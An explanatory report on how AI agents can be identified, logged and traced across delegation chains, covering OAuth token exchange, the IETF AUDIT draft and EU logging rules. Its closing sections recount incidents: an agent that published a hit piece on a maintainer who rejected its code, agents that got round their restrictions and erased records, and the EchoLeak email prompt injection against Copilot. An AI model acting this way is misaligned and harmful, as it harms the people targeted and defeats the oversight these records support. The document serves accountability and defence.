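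Agent cards, which are public files describing an agent or the service behind it, cover some of the attributes in an ID. In Google's A2A, a protocol agents use to communicate with one another, the card lists the agent's name, web address, skills and login requirements. Its publisher can sign it, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that no outsider confirms the contents, so a dishonest operator can publish false information. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) proposes a card for signed web traffic that would list the sender's identity, purpose, keys and expected rate of requests. Both cards are closer to a system card than to a tail number because they describe a service rather than one of its running agents.

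Companies come closest to identifying instances inside their own networks. SPIFFE is a standard for giving short-lived certificates to running programs. The issuing software first checks details such as the program's packaged version and the machine account it runs under. Block, a payments company, already uses SPIFFE and related standards for agents. But the certificate belongs to a running process, which isn't quite an instance in Chan and colleagues' sense, because one process may serve many users and a conversation may move between machines. Ramil and colleagues add that SPIFFE doesn't establish which model is running.

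Most organisations are well behind Block. In a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% treated agents as having their own identities, and 45.6% ran them on shared keys. A draft that adapts these standards to agents was still unfinished in April 2026, and its security considerations section contained only the words "TODO Security".

OAuth, the standard behind most access tokens, has a related weakness. Each application that requests access has a client identifier, but engineers at a recent IETF meeting in San Francisco discussed how loosely people have distinguished a piece of software from one running copy of it. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, concludes from that debate that knowing which software sent a request does little to help a service decide whether to allow it, and that a service can often check an agent's permission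 without learning who gave it. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, notes that the group's proposals for agents differ in maturity and that discussing them doesn't make them standards.

NIST's project *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* has not yet produced a method of identification. According to the project page, the agency has published a summary of the comments it received and will release further material in stages.

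| System | State in 2026 | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| **Web Bot Auth signature** | Draft standard, in partial use | The operator |
| **Hashed User ID** | Available to websites | An account with the operator, not an instance |
| **A2A agent card** | In use | The software, as its publisher describes it |
| **Signature Agent Card** | Draft | The operator and its service |
| **SPIFFE certificate** | In use inside companies | A running process, which may or may not match one instance |
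| **OAuth client identifier** | In wide use | Usually the software, sometimes a running copy |
| **NIST project** | Planning | Nothing yet |

Even a finished standard would miss agents that work through the user's own browser. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for businesses and public services, warns that such an agent may look like an ordinary logged-in customer to a website. He advises services to check an agent's credentials when it has any, and to limit important actions in every case, such as with a spending cap or a request for confirmation. If the wholesaler had rung the restaurant before sending 300 kilograms of fish to a new customer, it could have prevented the delivery without knowing that an agent was involved.

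## What should a record of an agent's activity contain?

An identifier on the fish order would lead the wholesaler to the start-up, but the start-up could find the cause of the mistake only if it had kept the right information.

### Monitoring and recording

A record of an agent's activity lets people later investigate questions that nobody thought of at the time, whereas real-time monitoring can discard the data as soon as it has checked them.

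Monitoring works best for clear rules. Chan and colleagues suggest using it to catch agents that use forbidden tools, leak sensitive information or exceed a usage cap, and to flag behaviour that is merely unusual. A program can also watch many agents together. If the prices of several competing agents move in step, the agents may be colluding, though a single agent raising its price is no cause for concern. The program could also flag an agent that is gaining a lot of influence, for example by starting many sub-agents, and pause it until the user approves. Banks similarly freeze accounts when they suspect fraud.

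Requiring approval might not have protected the restaurant. Even if the start-up's software had held the order for confirmation because it cost more than 1,000 euros, the office manager, who wanted the fish, could easily have confirmed it without reading the address.

A record is more useful for a mistake like this and for slow harms such as bias in hiring. Records can also improve monitoring, because investigators who find a new kind of misbehaviour in old records can write a rule to catch it next time. But a record doesn't prevent harm by itself, and in this example the fish is already at the restaurant by the time anyone reads it.

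Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that some cloud providers promised certain customers not to log what they sent to a model, as long as automated monitoring for abuse continued. Google's promise still allowed it to keep logs for 72 hours. If the purchasing app had used such a service and the restaurant owner had waited four days to complain, the model provider would have had no logs left to search.

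### What to record, and who can record it

No single party sees everything that might matter.

| What to record | In the fish order | Who can record it |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompts and approvals** | The office manager's request, and any confirmation she gave | The deployer; the user can keep a copy |
| **Tool calls and their results** | The web page the agent opened, the text it found there and the order it sent | The deployer; the service provider sees only what reaches its own system |
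| **Memory changes** | The wrong address, if the agent saved it for next time | The deployer |
| **Reasoning text** | The working that the model wrote out before it chose an address | The model provider; the deployer, if the model provider shares it |
| **The agent's state** | The version of the app, its settings and how long the agent had been running | The deployer |
| **Effects** | The delivery of 300 kilograms of fish to the restaurant | The service provider |

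The deployer's records are the most useful for understanding the agent. Chan and colleagues add that a service provider's records may reveal more about the effects of the service. Service providers also have their own reasons to keep records, such as learning how to prevent abuse. The wholesaler might discover that many agents misread its delivery form, which no single deployer would notice.

The user's copy matters most in a dispute about what the user told the agent to do. If the start-up claimed that the office manager had typed the restaurant's address herself, her copy of the request could disprove the claim. But someone who runs an agent on their own machine may hold the only full record and have little reason to hand it over.

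### How much detail, and for how long?

A deployer might keep only a summary of each task, a sample of tasks, or every input and output. Chan and colleagues also suggest recording only actions that are significant enough. That would save storage and protect privacy, but it could easily leave out the cause of a failure. For the fish order, such a record would show the wrong address but not where it came from.

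A full record would include the page as the agent saw it, which helps because the page may have changed since. But a full record would cost more to store, take more expertise to analyse and contain far more information about the office manager and her employer. Chan and colleagues therefore reserve the most detailed records mainly for agents in high-risk settings.

Some harms take a long time to appear, so a deployer may need to keep records long after the agent has stopped running. By the time anyone notices a slight bias in a hiring agent, the company may have replaced the agent several times, perhaps giving each new one the same instructions and memory. Investigators would have to combine the records of all these agents to see the bias.

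A deployer could keep full records for a few months and a reduced version for years. To study bias in an agent's decisions about applicants, for example, investigators need the applicants' details and the decisions, but probably not every web page the agent opened. But the deployer has to choose what to drop before it knows which harm it will be looking for.

### Four kinds of record

Even if every party keeps good records, an investigator may be unable to fit them together. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose a common structure for these records in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*. They work at the telecoms company Ericsson and the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, but submitted the proposal to the IETF as individuals in September. It is an early draft with no formal standing.

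They complain that ordinary logs typically record a payment but not what the user wanted or who approved it. In their example, a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. She can't tell which of the three agents made the mistake, so she doesn't know whom to ask for a refund.

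Under the draft, each party records its own part, and all the records of one task share a number. (How that number travels from agent to agent is a separate problem.) The draft defines four types of record:

- An **interaction record** covers what passes between a person and an agent, such as prompts, replies, approvals and refusals. It can also cover a conversation between two agents. In the fish order, it would contain the office manager's request.
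- An **action record** covers what an agent does to another system, such as placing the order.
- A **delegation record** shows who gave authority to whom, for what and within which limits. If the purchasing agent had started a sub-agent to compare prices, this record might state that the sub-agent could read price lists but not buy anything.
- An **authorization transition record** covers a change in what an agent may do. For instance, the office manager might raise its spending limit from 1,000 to 5,000 euros halfway through the task.

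Each change to an agent's permissions needs its own record, because an agent may work for weeks and each action should be judged by what the agent was allowed to do at the time. An auditor can read these records in order to work out which permissions were in force at any moment.

The draft includes a sample action record, which shows that at 10:00 on 14 May 2026, agent 42, acting for user 123, asked a calendar service to create an event. The user had directly given the agent permission to write to the calendar until 11:00. The record also contains identifying numbers for itself, the whole task, and the interaction record that led to the action.

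This sample doesn't include the event itself. A matching record for the fish would show that the agent had placed an order, when and for whom, but not the delivery address. Kühlewind and Birkholz prefer to store tool output elsewhere and put only its hash in the record, which protects privacy. An investigator would then also need the stored content, and could use the hash to check that nobody had changed it.

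The samples also show, probably by accident, how an auditor would use such records. In an authorization transition record for the same task, the user grants permission at 10:02 to write to the calendar, two minutes after the agent had already done so. The samples are only illustrations, but an auditor who found this in real records would want to know how the agent could write to the calendar before the user had allowed it.

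### Why an agent's own record is weak evidence

If the restaurant demanded compensation, the start-up would have a motive to edit its records. A faulty or manipulated agent might also describe its actions wrongly. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore design their system to assume that nobody can trust the agent. They accept that an agent's own records are useful for running it, but argue that those records can't settle a dispute with an outsider.

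The draft's main remedy is to have several parties keep records independently. The wholesaler would record the order as it arrived, whatever the agent reported sending, and a separate auditing service would collect and sign the records. The draft is not entirely clear about who writes the action record. In its overview, the agent does, but other passages call for a record made where the action takes effect, which suggests the wholesaler. A later version should settle this, because a record from the wholesaler would be much stronger evidence for or against the start-up than one from the start-up's own software.

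The draft also allows a cheaper arrangement, in which each agent's operator stores its own records and sends copies to the other agent's operator. This requires more trust in the operators, although two operators with opposing interests would at least hold copies of the same records.

Attestation, one of two further optional safeguards, shows which software was running, and in what configuration, when it made a record. The start-up could use it to show that the normal version of the purchasing app, not a doctored one, produced the record of the fish order. The weakest form is a statement signed by the agent's own software, and the strongest includes evidence about the machine and its software that an outside verifier can check. If no such evidence exists, the record can include that fact, which an auditor may find informative.

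A transparency log lets people add entries but not remove them. If the start-up registers a record there, it gets a receipt and can't later deny that the record existed or change what it contained. The log also can't give different auditors different histories. If the start-up registered the record of the fish order on Monday with the restaurant's address, and produced a version with the correct address on Wednesday, anyone could see that the two didn't match. The start-up could keep the content private by registering only a hash, but people with access to the log would still learn that something had happened at that time.

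Neither safeguard ensures that a record is true. An attested app can copy the wrong address, and a transparency log will preserve false records along with accurate ones. The start-up could also alter a record before registering it, or never register it at all. The shared numbers offer some protection, because they expose a gap when one record refers to another that nobody can produce. The verifier or the operator of the transparency log might also be dishonest, so Kühlewind and Birkholz advise anyone worried about this to use more than one of each.

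The draft lists three problems that its design doesn't solve. A service may refuse to record what happened on its side. If the operators in every role conspire, their records would all agree but could all be false. And no record can give the underlying model good aims. The draft describes the uncooperative service as an adversary, but a small wholesaler that never installed the software would leave the same gap, and that is likely to be far more common. The draft still lacks a detailed security analysis, and others would have to write most of the technical specifications it calls for.

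### What European law requires

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act will soon require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The Act counts systems that screen job applicants as high-risk, but not an app that orders fish. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks, notice major changes to the system and monitor how it works in use.

The Act mostly leaves open what a log should contain. It sets a minimum only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result. Article 12 requires nothing like the draft's delegation record, so a hiring system could comply without recording which of several agents rejected an applicant.

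The Act uses "provider" and "deployer" differently from the researchers. In the Act, a provider is a company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, while a deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work. If the Act's logging rules covered the fish order, the start-up would be the provider and the events company would be the deployer.

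Providers and deployers must both keep the logs they control for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, a law firm's copy of the text, sets out the duty on providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duty on deployers. Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. The retention period must suit the system's purpose, so six months may be too short for a hiring system whose bias takes years to appear. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can override the minimum.

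None of these duties applies yet. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they belong to regulated products, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

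The amendment didn't change the wording of the three logging articles, but it lets the Commission limit some duties for regulated products if other laws protect people equally well. This power covers Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26. The Commission could therefore relax a manufacturer's duty to build logging into a medical device, but a hospital would still have to keep any logs it controlled.

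Companies also lack a finished standard for these logs. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that an international standard had reached its final draft and that a related European one had entered a formal round of comments. The international draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, sets common requirements for recording events and a model for organising the information. The European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, is due to be published on 30 May 2027, which would give companies about six months before the first duties apply.

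### What the Model Context Protocol provides

Most agents outside the high-risk categories will keep whatever records their operators choose, and the common technical standards don't yet help much. The obvious one to consider is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting agents to other software. Developers now download its software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times as often as at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

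Duraphe argued in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* (September 2026) that the protocol had become better at controlling access but still lacked built-in standards for tracing and logging. A company can now decide centrally which agents may use which systems, but after an incident it may be unable to establish what an agent did or who authorised it.

Duraphe is right about logging but only partly right about tracing. The July release of the Model Context Protocol (2026) standardized the names of the fields that carry tracing information, so that tools built with different software kits can label their records consistently. These fields help connect existing records, but they don't determine what anyone records or how long they keep it.

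The Model Context Protocol is withdrawing its Logging function. Its changelog (2026) advises developers not to add support for the function, and to use either a program's ordinary error output or OpenTelemetry, a general open standard for collecting data about how software runs. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, describes the function as a way for a tool to send log messages to the agent's software. Investigators will lose little when it is removed, which can't happen before July 2027, because it was never a system for keeping evidence.

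General logging tools may well record an agent's activity better than a special function in the protocol. But each company still decides what to record and how long to keep it. If the start-up had used the protocol, it could have given every tool call in the fish order the same tracking number and still deleted the text of the wrong web page that night.

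## How can actions be traced when agents delegate to other agents?

When companies' agents delegate to one another, each company can keep a complete log and still be unable to explain a mistake if nothing connects the entries in different logs. Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a traveller who asks for a cheap flight. Her request passes through her own agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket that she can't cancel.

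Suppose the traveller typed "the cheapest economy ticket to Lisbon on Friday, at most 300 euros", and her agent passed this on in full. The agency's agent then asked the airline's agent only for a seat to Lisbon. The airline's agent sold it the last seat on the plane, in business class, for 1,900 euros. The mistake was the agency's, but the traveller has no way of knowing that.

### What each company sees on its own

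| Whose records | What they show | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| **The traveller's agent** | Her request, the message to the agency and a confirmation for 1,900 euros | What the agency asked the airline for |
| **The agency's agent** | A request with a limit of 300 euros, and an order to the airline without one | What the traveller herself typed |
| **The airline's agent** | An order from the agency for a seat to Lisbon, and the sale | The price limit, and the part played by the traveller's agent |

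The agency has the two messages that reveal the mistake. But its staff would have to find them among all the requests it handled that day, and it is also the company that would owe her a refund.

Booking a flight is easier to trace than most things agents do, because the ticket has a passenger's name and a booking number. If one agent asks another to tidy a shared folder and some files disappear, there may be no similar identifier to search for.

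### How shared tracing connects the records

Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that every request carry three extra pieces of information. The trace identifier is a number that stays the same for the whole task. The parent reference gives the number of the record that led directly to this one. The delegation chain lists who passed authority to whom, from the user to the acting agent. The records for the flight booking might look like this, all with the same trace identifier.

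| Record | What happened | Parent | Delegation chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | The traveller asks for an economy ticket for at most 300 euros | None | Traveller |
| **2** | Her agent sends the full request to the agency's agent | 1 | Traveller, her agent |
| **3** | The agency's agent orders a seat, with no price limit | 2 | Traveller, her agent, agency's agent |
| **4** | The airline's agent issues a ticket for 1,900 euros | 3 | Traveller, her agent, agency's agent, airline's agent |

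An investigator who starts from the ticket can now work backwards. Record 4 leads to record 3, which has no price limit, and record 3 leads to record 2, which has one. The limit therefore disappeared at the agency.

If the traveller's agent had asked five agencies for quotes, all of their records would share the same trace identifier, and only the parent references would show which request led to the purchase. The delegation chain shows whose authority each agent acted under. Each step adds a name to the chain, and under the draft, nobody may remove or reorder the earlier names.

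However, the chain doesn't show what the agents told one another, so it would look the same if the traveller's own agent had omitted the price limit. To find out which agent omitted it, the investigator also needs the messages themselves, or at least a record of the limits each agent passed on.

The chain also doesn't show whose interests an agent served. Kühlewind and Birkholz treat all three agents as delegates in one chain, but the airline's agent works for the seller. It received an order but probably no authority to act for the traveller. An investigator would want to know which side an agent worked for, because picking an expensive ticket is a failure for a buyer's agent but may be what the seller wanted from its own.

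The draft suggests sending the three pieces of information in headers, which are extra lines sent with a web request, or inside an access token. It would build on Trace Context, a standard engineers already use to follow a request through a company's systems. Trace Context needs additions to cover identity and permissions.

### Using a person's password or acting in one's own name

An agent can appear in the chain only if it acts under its own name. The easiest way to let an agent book flights is to give it the traveller's password for the travel agency's website. The website then records that she bought the ticket, and she would struggle to prove that she hadn't chosen it herself. The agent can also do anything else she can do there, such as spend her loyalty points or change her phone number.

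With delegated authority, the agent keeps a separate identity and shows that the traveller has allowed it to act for her. OAuth has a method for this called token exchange, published in 2020 as RFC 8693. The agent sends a token that represents the traveller to an authorization server, the software that issues tokens, and can add one that represents itself. The server returns a new token with a subject, the person on whose behalf the agent acts, and an actor, the agent itself. When the agency's agent takes over, a further exchange makes it the actor and places the previous actor inside:

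```
{
  "sub": "traveller",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agency-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "travellers-agent" }
  }
}
```

The airline can see from this that the agency's agent is acting for the traveller and that her own agent acted for her earlier. Under the standard, the airline should consider only the subject and the current actor when deciding whether to accept the order, as the earlier actors are listed only for information. To reject orders that passed through an agent it distrusts, the airline would need its own rule.

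Token exchange doesn't guarantee that the agent will be visible, because the standard also allows a token with a subject and no actor. Unlike a password, such a token can restrict the agent to certain actions, but it would still look to the airline as if the traveller were acting herself.

Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft is inconsistent about who the subject of a token is. According to its text, the subject of every token issued for a task is a human user, but in its sample token the subject is the agent, and the user appears only in the separate tracing information. A service that read only the ordinary OAuth fields in the sample wouldn't learn that the agent was acting for anyone.

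Agents can also share tokens without asking a server for a new one. Flanagan notes that many tokens work for whoever holds them. If the traveller's agent handed its token to the agency's agent, the airline couldn't tell which of them was using it. OAuth can already bind a token to a private key, so that the token is useless to anyone who can't prove they hold the key. The agency's agent would then need its own token, and the exchange would add it to the chain. In September the IETF's OAuth group discussed another way to do this, using signed web requests.

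### Passing on less authority at each step

Kühlewind and Birkholz expect a sub-agent to receive narrower permissions than the agent that instructs it. The traveller might allow her agent to buy flights for up to 300 euros this week. Her agent might then allow the agency's agent to buy one economy ticket to Lisbon, for up to 300 euros, within the next hour. An attacker who took control of the agency's agent couldn't use that permission to buy a second ticket or a more expensive one.

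The draft leaves enforcement to the service where the action takes effect. In this case, the airline's system would have compared the price with the limit in the token and refused the sale, whereas tracing could only have explained the purchase afterwards.

But software can enforce a limit only if somebody has stated it precisely. OAuth permissions are often short labels, such as `calendar.write`, and a label such as `flights.buy` would cover business class too. A 2023 extension, Rich Authorization Requests, allows a token to include details such as an amount of money, but no field can define "cheap". Since the traveller never mentioned cancellation, a 280-euro ticket that she couldn't cancel would have passed every check.

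Somebody also has to stop agents from passing on more permissions than they have. Within one company, the authorization server can refuse to issue a token with broader permissions. Between companies, each server has to decide how far to trust the other's tokens. A separate OAuth proposal on carrying authorization from one organisation to another was still a draft in July.

In the samples from Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft, an agent with permission to write to a calendar until 11:00 allows a sub-agent to send email until 10:30. An auditor would want to look into this because, although the time limit is tighter, none of the samples shows that the agent itself was allowed to send email. It might have received that permission in another token. If it hadn't, it delegated authority it never had, and the delegation record would show when and to whom.

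### Why the draft has two chains

The draft keeps two versions of the delegation chain because a service needs proof before it accepts an order, while an investigator needs a list that is easy to search later.

The access token holds the signed chain in the nested actor fields shown above. The authorization server signs the token, so the airline can check that nobody has changed the chain since and can rely on it when deciding whether to sell. This takes some work, because every new agent needs another token exchange and every recipient needs a reason to trust the server's key.

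The tracing chain is a plain list of names that travels with the request and goes into every record. Investigators can search it without keys, long after the token has expired. But an agent that handles the request could leave out a name or add a false one.

The sample action record contains only the unsigned tracing chain, while the signed chain stays in the token. If the airline deletes old tokens, an auditor may have only the unsigned chain. An auditing service could sign the record, but the chain might already have been wrong when the service received it.

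Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore call for a method of reconciling the token with the tracing chain, but nobody has yet specified one. If the token named both the traveller's agent and the agency's agent, for example, but the chain named only the agency's, an auditor would know that somebody had left the traveller's agent out of the chain.

A careless or dishonest authorization server could omit an earlier agent from the signed chain when it issued a new token, and the signature would still be valid. Kühlewind and Birkholz mention another draft, on cryptographically verifiable chains, as one possible format.

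### Links between agents and the agents they start

*IDs for AI Systems* describes links between related instances, which connect an agent to its ancestors (the agents that created it) and its descendants (the agents it created). Chan and colleagues give the example of a user who has an agent make scam phone calls. The agent starts several sub-agents, perhaps with different deployers, and each one calls people through the same telephone company. The company receives each sub-agent's ID and stores it with the record of the call.

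When victims complain, the telephone company informs the police, who use the stored IDs to contact the sub-agents' deployers. The police may need a warrant to see the deployers' logs. They then follow the ancestor links to the original agent and its user, and that agent's descendant links could lead them to sub-agents that nobody has complained about yet.

These links wouldn't help much with the flight. The traveller's agent didn't create the agency's agent, and the agency's agent didn't create the airline's, so all three IDs could be complete and still not link to one another. A delegation chain connects the three agents because it records who instructed whom. The ancestor and descendant links are more useful for stopping everything a faulty or malicious agent has started, because they stay with the agents after the original task ends.

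Chan and colleagues conclude that, on a conservative view, the IDs would save the police time but wouldn't enable an otherwise impossible investigation. They point out that even without the IDs, the police could ask internet providers to trace the scammers' network addresses, if the telephone company had kept them.

### Where the trail breaks

Chan and colleagues' example depends on several deployers cooperating. If an agent at one deployer starts a sub-agent at another, the second deployer may see only a new request from a customer. That deployer can add an ancestor link only if the first agent supplies its ID. A scammer could choose a deployer that doesn't issue IDs, or run the agents on their own machines. Chan and colleagues suggest that the telephone company could require an ID before it lets an agent make calls.

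Companies also build on each other's agents. One deployer might run a system for a second deployer, which modifies the system and offers it to its own customers. Chan and colleagues leave most of this problem to future work, but say the first deployer would probably need the second's help to get an ID to the end user. For example, the start-up with the purchasing app would have to pass on its model provider's ID.

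Who can fix a gap in the record of who delegated to whom depends on how the companies are related. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations: one organisation controls all the agents, several organisations have agreed on common rules, or the agents meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. A company can require all its own agents to pass the record on. The agency and the airline could include the same requirement in a contract. The traveller's agent may have no agreement with either company, so the link between the ticket and the traveller is the part of the record most likely to be missing.

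Some companies will hide part of the chain. A full chain would show the airline which agents had already worked on the task, and could make it easier to follow the user's activity from one service to another. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore suggest that a company could replace the chain with a meaningless code before a request leaves its network, and keep the key in its own records. An investigator could then trace the request only if the company had kept the key and agreed to look up the code.

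Other participants will drop the chain simply because their systems have no place to record it. Sweeney (2026), an engineer who commented on the proposal, asked for guidance on chains in which some steps don't use OAuth. Many services still rely on cookies, which keep a browser logged in, or on API keys, which are long passwords for software. If the agency's agent used the agency's API key to place the order, the airline would record only that the agency had bought a ticket. The agency could still link the purchase to the traveller's request by keeping the airline's booking number with its own record of that request.

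People can also break the trail by copying text. Suppose the traveller's agent finds a flight and she pastes its answer into a chat with the agency's agent. The pasted text has no trace identifier, so the agency's records show a new request from a person. If her agent had misread the date, the mistake would appear in those records as the traveller's own choice. A user could also do this deliberately, pasting an old agent's instructions into a new one to avoid an ancestor link.

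A partial trail is often enough to trace an honest mistake. If the chain stops at the agency, the traveller at least knows whom to ask next. A scammer can create a gap wherever it helps most, so tracing scams works only to the extent that services refuse requests without a complete chain. An airline that refused them would lose sales, at least while few agents can supply such a chain.

### The IETF's AUDIT proposal

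No finished standard yet covers the whole route from the traveller to the ticket. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF in May 2026 for a session on the subject, aiming to set up a working group to write such a standard. These "Birds of a Feather" sessions are initial discussions, according to the IETF's *Birds of a Feather (BOF)*.

The proposal overlapped with other groups' existing work. Kühlewind and Birkholz told the OAuth group that AUDIT would probably depend on its standards for authorization and delegation. In *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026), on the IETF's RATS mailing list, Thomas Fossati saw "quite a lot of overlap" with OAuth and with WIMSE, a group that works on identities for running programs. The September version of the draft presents the architecture as a way to combine existing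 standards without redefining them.

The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July, and the request's public history doesn't include a reason. Later that month, it held a related session in Vienna aimed at forming a working group on protocols for communication between agents, according to draft minutes (IETF, 2026).

AUDIT got its session in November, at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco. The agenda excluded presentations of particular solutions and set aside 30 of the 90 minutes for an open discussion of the group's scope and draft charter. Speakers were to present uses of auditing for consumers, for companies that set up cloud services, and for records of speech and text. It is still unclear whether a working group will follow.

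Flanagan, who wrote about the San Francisco meetings on 1 December, asks what a service needs to know about a sub-agent. The airline needs to know that the agency's agent may spend 300 euros on one economy ticket, and perhaps whom to contact if something goes wrong, while an investigator needs to see the whole chain of delegation. A standard that showed every participant the whole chain would be simpler to write, but companies and users would have more reason to avoid it.

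## Do identifiers and records help after an agent causes harm?

After an agent causes harm, somebody has to notice the harm, find and stop the agent, and establish who is responsible. People can already do some of this without identifiers.

| Step | What people can do now | What an identifier could add |
|---|---|---|
| **Notice the harm** | Victims and website operators complain | It shows that complaints from different websites concern the same agent |
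| **Find the agent** | Websites check their access tokens; investigators trace network addresses and payments | It leads to the deployer and to one session in the deployer's log |
| **Stop the agent** | Each website revokes the agent's token or blocks its address | The deployer can stop the agent everywhere, along with any sub-agents linked to it |
| **Establish who is responsible** | Courts order companies to hand over records | It shows which records to ask for, but not who was at fault |

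### Two invented cases

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues compare IDs with existing methods in two hypothetical cases. In one, an agent constantly looks for films, products and other things to recommend to its user. It visits search engines, shops and discussion forums, and gives its ID to each. Then it malfunctions and starts to spam the forums.

Each forum could already revoke the agent's token or block its network address, but the agent could carry on elsewhere. If a forum reported the agent's ID to the deployer, and so did a search engine that the agent was overloading, the deployer's staff could see that both complaints were about the same agent and shut it down.

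With a good interface, the user might notice the problem and stop the agent without help. Chan and colleagues therefore present IDs as a backup for users who are careless or have many agents running. They also acknowledge that the deployer might ignore the complaints, and that how much damage such an agent would do is unclear.

In the other case, the scam phone calls, Chan and colleagues concede that IDs may only save the police time. Saving time can still matter, because the calls continue until someone stops the agents, and deployers delete old logs. Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days in 2025, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), so investigators who took six weeks to reach the company might find nothing. A network address may also lead only to a deployer's servers, which thousands of agents share. But scammers can avoid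 deployers that issue IDs, so IDs are likely to help more with faulty agents whose users have nothing to hide.

### Two real incidents

In February 2026, an agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a small code improvement to Matplotlib, an open-source library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the library, rejected it. As Willison (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

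Shambaugh could see the agent's account on GitHub, the site where it had submitted the code, but not who ran the agent. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported that the agent was still active there after the attack and that nobody had claimed responsibility. The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. He called the project a social experiment, apologised, and said he had neither asked for the post nor read it before it appeared, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such cases, lists the deployer as unknown.

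An ID would probably have helped only if GitHub had required one. The operator ran the agent himself using OpenClaw, an open-source program, so there was no separate deployer to issue an ID. He also switched between models from several providers, each of which probably saw only part of what the agent did. The operator therefore probably had the fullest record, so outsiders had little way to check his claim that he hadn't read the post.

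In another case, investigators had a suspect from the start but lacked records. For *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026), of the company Asymmetric Security, spent 48 hours searching public data to look into reports that OpenAI's agents had targeted the Australian government and other organisations between March and September. They found that the agents had entered some staging environments, which are test versions of websites, and had probed the sites of other organisations, including the Mayo Clinic.

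One clue was a message that an agent left on a public wiki, asking for Australian health data and ways to retrieve them. An administrator deleted it, but a copy survived. Such traces suggest that the agents had a research task, possibly as part of a test, and got around their restrictions when they couldn't find the data. But some of their methods erased records or left them inaccessible. The investigators therefore couldn't rule out from public data alone that the agents had reached sensitive information, and an ID wouldn't have ruled it out either.

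### What investigators need

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of incidents into three kinds, each of which requires different evidence. All three could have contributed to the fish order.

| Kind of cause | Possible example in the fish order | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **System factors**: how the developer trained the model and built the software around it | The app never compares a delivery address with the customer's account | Technical documents and a list of recent changes |
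| **Contextual factors**: the task, the tools and the information the agent found | The web page listed two businesses with similar names | The user's request and the page as the agent saw it |
| **Cognitive errors**: failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | The agent took the restaurant's address for the events company's | The agent's actions and the reasoning text the model wrote |

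"Cognitive errors" here means visible flaws in an agent's behaviour and doesn't imply that agents think like people. Distinguishing the causes helps because they suggest different repairs. The start-up could add an address check, for example, or keep the agent away from confusing pages.

Investigators may also need to run the agent again under the same conditions. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend that incident reports list the exact versions of the model and the app, along with the settings and tools. The reports could include logs with private details removed, and deployers could keep the full logs and show them to investigators on request. After a severe incident, investigators might also need access to the model's inner workings.

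Public reports rarely contain enough detail to explain an incident. In 2025, researchers discovered EchoLeak, a flaw in the AI office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues couldn't tell from the public notices whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. They would need Copilot's logs and reasoning text to investigate this, and documents on its defences to judge whether the fix was adequate.

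Even then, the answer might remain uncertain, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its decision. Ezell and colleagues also point out that no secure system exists for sharing such sensitive records, and that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse them.

### Finding the mistake in a log

A log can run to more than a hundred steps, so researchers have tested whether AI models can find the mistake. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents worked together to answer questions. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours identifying the agent and step responsible for each failure. They looked for the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial answers and settled those by discussion.

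The researchers called this collection Who&When and tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on it. When the model read the whole log at once, it named the right agent 53.5% of the time. It was better at finding the exact step when it read one step at a time, but it was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guessing. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, it almost never found the right step.

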